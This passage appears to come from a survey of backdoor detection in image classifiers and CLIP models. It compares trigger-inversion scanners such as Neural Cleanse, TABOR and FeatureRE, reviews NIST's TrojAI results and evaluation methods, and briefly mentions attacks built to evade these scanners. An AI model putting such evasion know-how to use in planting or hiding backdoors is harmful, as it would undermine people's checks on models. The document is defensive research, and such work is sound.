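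The false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the scores for 50 clean labels were normally distributed, about two-thirds of clean models would have at least one score above 2. Only one of the ten clean models did, so the scores probably have a shorter upper tail, but ten models are too few to be sure. The true target was always among the 50 labels the scanner checked. Scanning those labels took less than an hour, so a defender who had to check all 1,000 ImageNet labels might need up to 20 hours.

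According to the paper, the scanner needs about 1,000 images because the recovered triggers get worse with fewer. On BadCLIP, an attack designed for prompt tuning, the triggers' average success rate fell from 95% with 1,000 images to 89% with 500 and 60% with 100. But if the batch size stayed at 32, a single pass has only 16 steps with 500 images and four with 100. Another test used all 1,000 images but doubled the batch size, which also gives 16 steps, and the success rate was again 89%. The shorter search may therefore explain much of the drop, and several passes through a smaller set might work just as well.

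Unrelated images can reveal these backdoors because the trigger works on almost any image. The BadCLIP trigger succeeded on 97% of images from classes that weren't in the tuning data. A class-conditional backdoor would probably be much harder to find this way, since the unrelated images might not include anything resembling its source class.

Fine-tuning with the recovered triggers also reduced the average attack success rate from 84% to 6% and hardly changed accuracy, but it requires labelled images from the actual task.

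### What does each missing resource cost?

| Method | What it needs from the model | Images the defender must supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | Clean images from the task | A mask and pattern for each label |
| DeepInspect | Weights | None | A generator of triggers |
| Data-free detector | Weights | None | A suspected label and a rough trigger shape |
| MM-BD | Weights | None | A suspected label |
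| CLIP-Inspector | Weights | About 1,000 unrelated pictures | A faint whole-image change for each label |
| B3D | Probabilities | Clean images from the task | A mask and pattern for each label |
| B3D-SS | Probabilities | None | A mask and pattern for each label |
| AEVA | Predicted label | 40 per class | A suspected label and a map of sensitive pixels |

These methods differ in many ways besides access, so the best evidence comes from papers that remove one resource and keep the rest the same. Losing clean images seems to have little effect on detection. B3D-SS was at most half a percentage point less accurate than B3D. The data-free detector had an AUC of 0.99 whether it started from noise or real photographs. CLIP-Inspector's triggers had a success rate of 95% with unrelated images and 99% with images from the task.

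The lack of clean images hurts repair more. After Chen and colleagues retrained their models on DeepInspect's triggers and substitute images, the planted triggers still worked 7% to 10% of the time. With real images, they could reduce this to about 3%.

Without access to the weights, a defender mainly needs more computation, as long as the model still returns probabilities. At each step, a gradient search passes each image forwards and backwards through the network once, while B3D passes it forwards 100 times. If the model returns only labels, the defender also can't recover a usable trigger. AEVA's map can show roughly where a small trigger is, but it doesn't provide a patch for filtering inputs or retraining the model.

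When a defender can only query a hosted model, the vendor can also replace that model after the scan, and a better search can't prevent this. A defender with the weights can keep using the exact file they checked.

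## How do these scanners perform in independent tests?

When other researchers ran Neural Cleanse on simple backdoors, it caught nearly all of them in *BAN*, about half in the 2020 TABOR paper and fewer than half in the tests by Qiu and colleagues. Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the scanner, so the differences in detection rate must come from the models, the settings or the people running the comparison.

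### What makes a test independent?

A test needs clean models as well as backdoored ones, because a scanner that flags everything will score 100% on a set where every model is backdoored. It also needs many models. If a scanner's true detection rate is 90%, a test on 20 backdoored models will usually give a result between 80% and 100%. With 200, the result will usually be between 86% and 94%.

The people who build the scanner also shouldn't know which test models have backdoors. If they do, they can keep adjusting the settings until the results look good, even without meaning to cheat. Whoever runs an older method for comparison shouldn't be promoting a newer one. Most published figures for Neural Cleanse don't meet this last condition, because they come from papers that propose a new scanner and use Neural Cleanse as the standard baseline.

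TrojAI comes closest to meeting the first three conditions. It helps less with the fourth, because its teams entered their own scanners.

### AUC and cross-entropy

TrojAI scored its teams in two ways. AUC measures how well a scanner ranks models. If *B* is the set of backdoored models, *C* the set of clean ones and *s* a model's score, then, leaving aside ties,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(b,c)\text{ with }s_b>s_c}{|B|\times|C|}$$

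Suppose a scanner gives two backdoored models scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUC is 0.75.

Cross-entropy treats each score as the probability *p* that the model has a backdoor, and compares it with the truth *y*, which is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one:

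$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Lower cross-entropy loss is better. A scanner that assigns every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931, which *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) uses as its baseline for random guessing.

The four scores in the example give a cross-entropy of 0.51. Suppose the scanner instead gave the more extreme scores 0.999, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.001. The AUC would still be 0.75 because the ranking is the same, but the cross-entropy would rise to 2.30, far worse than guessing. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) calls cross-entropy the stricter measure for this sort of reason.

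TrojAI started with cross-entropy as its main measure and later switched to AUC. According to Reese and colleagues, the early scanners were often right about which models had backdoors but gave badly calibrated probabilities. Teams spent much time on calibration and learned to avoid probabilities near 0 or 1 so that a single mistake wouldn't ruin their score.

A scanner can get a high AUC without choosing a threshold for calling a model backdoored, but a defender with one suspicious model needs a threshold because they have no other models to rank it against. Qiu and colleagues raise this objection to MNTD. They argue that it can't be used to judge a single model, despite its good AUC across many.

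### How TrojAI kept the answers hidden

NIST built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds it divided the models into training, test and holdout sets. Teams could download the training models, with labels showing which were backdoored, but never saw the other two sets. Each team uploaded its scanner in a software container, and NIST's server ran it with no network connection and sent back a score.

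The test models were withheld from the teams so that researchers couldn't inspect them by hand, because the programme's goal was scanners that work by themselves.

Although the answers were hidden, a team could submit roughly every 12 hours, so it could in principle use the scores to improve by trial and error without learning anything general about backdoors. NIST used the holdout models to check for this.

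The image models were also harder to scan than those in most papers. A model could have up to four triggers, some of which worked only on one class of traffic sign, only at a particular place in the image, or only in a particular colour. NIST often included correctly labelled training images with triggers that shouldn't work, so the model had to learn exactly when to respond. A similar trick roughly halved Neural Cleanse's detection rate in the class-subspace tests.

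NIST tried to keep clean models accurate too, because a scanner can easily mistake a badly trained model for a backdoored one. This only partly worked, and false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme. Many were ordinary classification errors that the teams had to filter out.

### The TrojAI results

These are the scores for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds. Each result gives the AUC first and then the cross-entropy.

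| Round | Training models | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 / 0.30 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 / 0.34 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 6.19 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 1.54 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 1.35 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | – | 0.86 / 0.48 | – |

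The differences between Purdue and SRI are small enough to be due to chance. An AUC of 0.90 is uncertain by about ±0.04 with 288 test models and about ±0.06 with 100. Indiana's scores are clearly worse. Its cross-entropy of 6.19 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities its scanner gave to the correct answers was 0.2%, although it still ranked models better than chance. A fairly small number of very confident mistakes could produce such a high cross-entropy.

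If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, a scanner with an AUC of 0.91 catches only about 60% of backdoored models when it wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Its best possible accuracy on an even mix of the two is about 83%.

A method that needs much less computation came close to that in one round. The pruning-based baseline of 2021 removes parts of the network and measures how its accuracy changes, without searching for a trigger. It correctly classified 70% of the models from the first round and 82% of those from the second, in less than a minute each on an ordinary processor. But it had an easier test than the teams did, because it was run with the best settings found for each architecture and on 2,104 models, which matches the size of the two public training sets.

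NIST's analysis of the September 2022 round covered 96 detectors from six teams, including some that don't use trigger inversion. Average accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the rest. Detection accuracy was more than 20% lower on backdoored models without Instagram filters as triggers than on those with them. A patch search can't reproduce a filter, but the teams typically detected filters by other means and reserved trigger inversion for polygon triggers, which seem to have been harder to detect.

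### Where does plain Neural Cleanse come in this ranking?

None of the scanners in the table is the original Neural Cleanse. Purdue used K-Arm, and SRI used the topological search of Hu and colleagues. The programme's table of inversion results has no row for Neural Cleanse.

The best available comparison is by Hu and colleagues, on models from the February 2021 round. They reported AUCs of 0.58 for Neural Cleanse and 0.92 for their own scanner. On the same normal assumption as before, that means catching 9% and 63% of backdoors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Because they were testing a rival to their own scanner, the 0.58 may understate Neural Cleanse a little, but the bias would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

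Much of this gap comes from the labelled training models. Hu and colleagues' method would catch only about 12% of backdoors if it used the usual MAD rule instead of its trained classifier. Reese and colleagues report that the classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

Some of Neural Cleanse's errors are probably false alarms caused by natural triggers. Ex-Ray, from the Purdue team, takes a trigger found by another scanner and checks which internal features it changes. If these are mostly features that already distinguish the source class from the target class, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's overall accuracy by 25%.

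The clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. This is unexpected, because adversarial training should make natural triggers rarer, and Reese and colleagues have no confirmed explanation.

Neural Cleanse would have been too slow for some later rounds. In August 2022 the programme moved to models that find several objects in one picture, and gave each scanner ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours because they had to consider many combinations of object, position and target. Purdue's replacement, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

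### Did the detectors overfit?

The test team looked for two kinds of overfitting. A detector might do well on the training models but badly on hidden models from the same round, or do well throughout its own round but fail on another.

In the February 2021 round, the second, third and fourth entries from Purdue's team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden test and holdout models. The fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, well enough to beat the round. Without hidden models, the team could easily have published one of the earlier versions with an excellent score.

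Reese and colleagues found no sign that the teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions. Scores on the test models were not significantly better than scores on the holdout models.

To look for the second kind, the test team ran detectors from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds:

- The best August detectors did slightly better than the rest on December's models but poorly, or only a little better, on February's.
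- One team's December detectors did well on their own round and poorly on both of the others.
- Purdue's February detectors did well on February's and August's models and reasonably on December's.
- SRI's February detectors did well only on February's.

All these rounds used synthetic traffic signs, so the models were much more alike than a random collection from the internet would be. A detector that works on one round but fails on the next isn't ready for models from unknown sources. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat because it used cross-entropy, which can give a detector a terrible score for poorly calibrated probabilities even if it ranks the new models well.

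Stacking several detectors improved results on the test models, but the benefit on the holdout models varied.

Plain Neural Cleanse has less opportunity to overfit in this way because it isn't trained on other models and its threshold is fixed at 2. It can still depend on search settings tuned on a particular dataset. The fixed threshold also can't adapt to a dataset where clean models regularly score above 2.

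### What trigger inversion still can't do

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. But they note that it takes a lot of computing power and assumes the trigger is consistent and small, at least in its effect on the network's internal features. They add that it can work less well when several triggers lead to the same label, or when an attacker disguises the trigger as an ordinary pattern in the data.

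The test is also limited because many of the early rounds used simple attacks, and the programme did little with more advanced ones. Its scores therefore measure how well scanners find backdoors that weren't designed to evade a particular scanner. The Indiana team developed an attack called GRASP for that purpose, and it evaded gradient-based detection without making the backdoor less effective.

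Competitions also reward methods that a defender with only one model can't use. *Linear Weight Classification* skips the trigger search and trains a logistic regression on the weights of models labelled as clean or backdoored. It was built for TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, another contest with collections of clean and backdoored networks. For TrojAI, the paper concentrates on rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. This approach suits a contest, but its results don't tell us much about how Neural Cleanse would perform on a single model.

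### Putting attacks and defences on one platform

Papers test their methods on different datasets, networks and triggers, so their results can't be compared. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tries to fix this with open-source software that includes 12 attacks and 15 defences, among them Neural Cleanse, TABOR and DeepInspect. The software describes every trigger by its shape, position, colours and transparency, so a researcher can hold these constant while changing the attack.

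Pang and colleagues found that these scanners often recover a trigger that overlaps with the planted one but isn't identical to it, much as Wang and colleagues had found for their simpler backdoors. They also found that unlearning can remove the original backdoor but create new weaknesses. Most defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Combinations of different kinds of defence, such as a model scanner and a filter on incoming images, were considerably more robust.

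They also found that a single pixel is enough for many attacks, with success rates above 95%. Neural Cleanse missed most of the one-pixel backdoors in the *MM-BD* tests, although in theory these should be the easiest for it to detect. Presumably its search failed to find the pixel.

### TABOR and K-Arm as somebody else's baseline

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared FeatureRE with four earlier scanners that reconstruct triggers. These included TABOR, K-Arm and DeepInspect, which they ran with the settings from the original papers and ten clean images per class. For each attack they trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

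| Scanner | BadNets | Filter | WaNet | IAD | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 20 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 of 20 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 2 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 20 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 1 of 20 |

On the three attacks without a fixed patch, TABOR detected 11 of 60 backdoored models, or 18%. It also wrongly flagged 15% of the clean models, so it could barely distinguish the two groups. K-Arm also detected 11 of the 60, but it had no false alarms, so its positive results were believable.

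FeatureRE did far better, as one would expect in the paper that introduced it. Wang, Mei and colleagues also tested it against an attack designed to defeat it by keeping the trigger's internal features from separating cleanly from ordinary ones. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, but the attack also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%.

### The rates side by side

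The next table lists these results with those from earlier sections. "Own" marks scanners tested by their inventors. The *BAN* results and the *MM-BD* results shown here come from models trained on CIFAR-10. The class-subspace figures count scans, with five scans per model.

| Test | Scanner | Triggers | Backdoors detected | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, 2019 | Neural Cleanse (own) | White squares, two Trojan Attack triggers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
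| TABOR paper, 2020 | Neural Cleanse | Patches of varied size, shape and position | 54 of 100 | 2 of 5 |
| TABOR paper, 2020 | TABOR (own) | The same | 100 of 100 | 0 of 5 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2022 | Neural Cleanse | Small white shapes, mostly in deep networks | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| *MM-BD*, 2022 | Neural Cleanse | BadNets patch | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| *MM-BD*, 2022 | Neural Cleanse | Blended noisy patch | 10 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
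| Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022 | TABOR | BadNets patch | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022 | TABOR | Filter, warping, changing triggers | 11 of 60 | 3 of 20 |
| *BAN*, 2024 | Neural Cleanse | BadNets and blended | 115 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| *BAN*, 2024 | Neural Cleanse | WaNet, IAD, BppAttack | 43 of 180 | 0 of 60 |
| *BAN*, 2024 | TABOR | BadNets and blended | 115 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
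| *BAN*, 2024 | TABOR | WaNet, IAD, BppAttack | 38 of 180 | 0 of 60 |
| Class-subspace paper, 2025, CIFAR-10 | Neural Cleanse | BadNets patch, few poisoned images | 45 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Class-subspace paper, 2025, TinyImageNet | Neural Cleanse | BadNets patch, few poisoned images | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

### Why are the rates so different?

Detection depends most on the kind of trigger. In *BAN*, Neural Cleanse's detection rate fell from 96% on simple backdoors to 24% on more elaborate ones, with the same testers and the same clean models. TABOR's rate fell by about as much in both papers that tested it this way. Within a single attack, detection also falls as the trigger grows, because a large enough patch no longer stands out from the patches found for clean labels.

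The dataset explains some of the false alarms, which were far more common on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in the class-subspace tests. Neural Cleanse flagged almost everything, so the perfect detection rate in the last row of the table is much less impressive than it looks.

But the dataset can't explain why different researchers get such different results on CIFAR-10. The share of clean models that Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged ranged from 0 of 60 in *BAN* to 13 of 30 in *MM-BD*. If the true rate were 28%, as in the class-subspace paper, the chance of no false alarms on 60 models would be less than one in 100 million. The testers must have run noticeably different searches or used noticeably different models. *MM-BD*, for instance, gave Neural Cleanse only ten images per class. A published false-alarm rate is of little use to a defender whose setup doesn't closely match the one in the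 paper.

Network depth could be another reason. Neural Cleanse failed on most of the deeper networks that Qiu and colleagues tried. In TrojAI's February 2021 round, though, architecture changed the accuracy of the best detectors by only about half a percentage point. Architecture mattered more in September 2022, when one team's detectors averaged 95% on one architecture and 67% on another. These detectors learned from training models, which may have let them adjust to each kind of network in a way that plain Neural Cleanse can't.

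Results may also depend on who ran the test. FeatureRE is the clearest example. In the paper that introduced it, it detected 37 of 40 models (93%) with WaNet or IAD backdoors and wrongly flagged 1 of 20 clean models. When Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it for *BAN*, it detected 117 of 180 models (65%) with WaNet, IAD or BppAttack backdoors and wrongly flagged 10 of 60 clean models. The second test included another attack and more network designs, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about every row marked "own", including the perfect scores for Neural Cleanse and TABOR.

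The most recent results have the same weakness, since the people who ran Neural Cleanse were also proposing its replacement. This applies to *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), where Neural Cleanse did no better than chance, and to the class-subspace paper of 2025.
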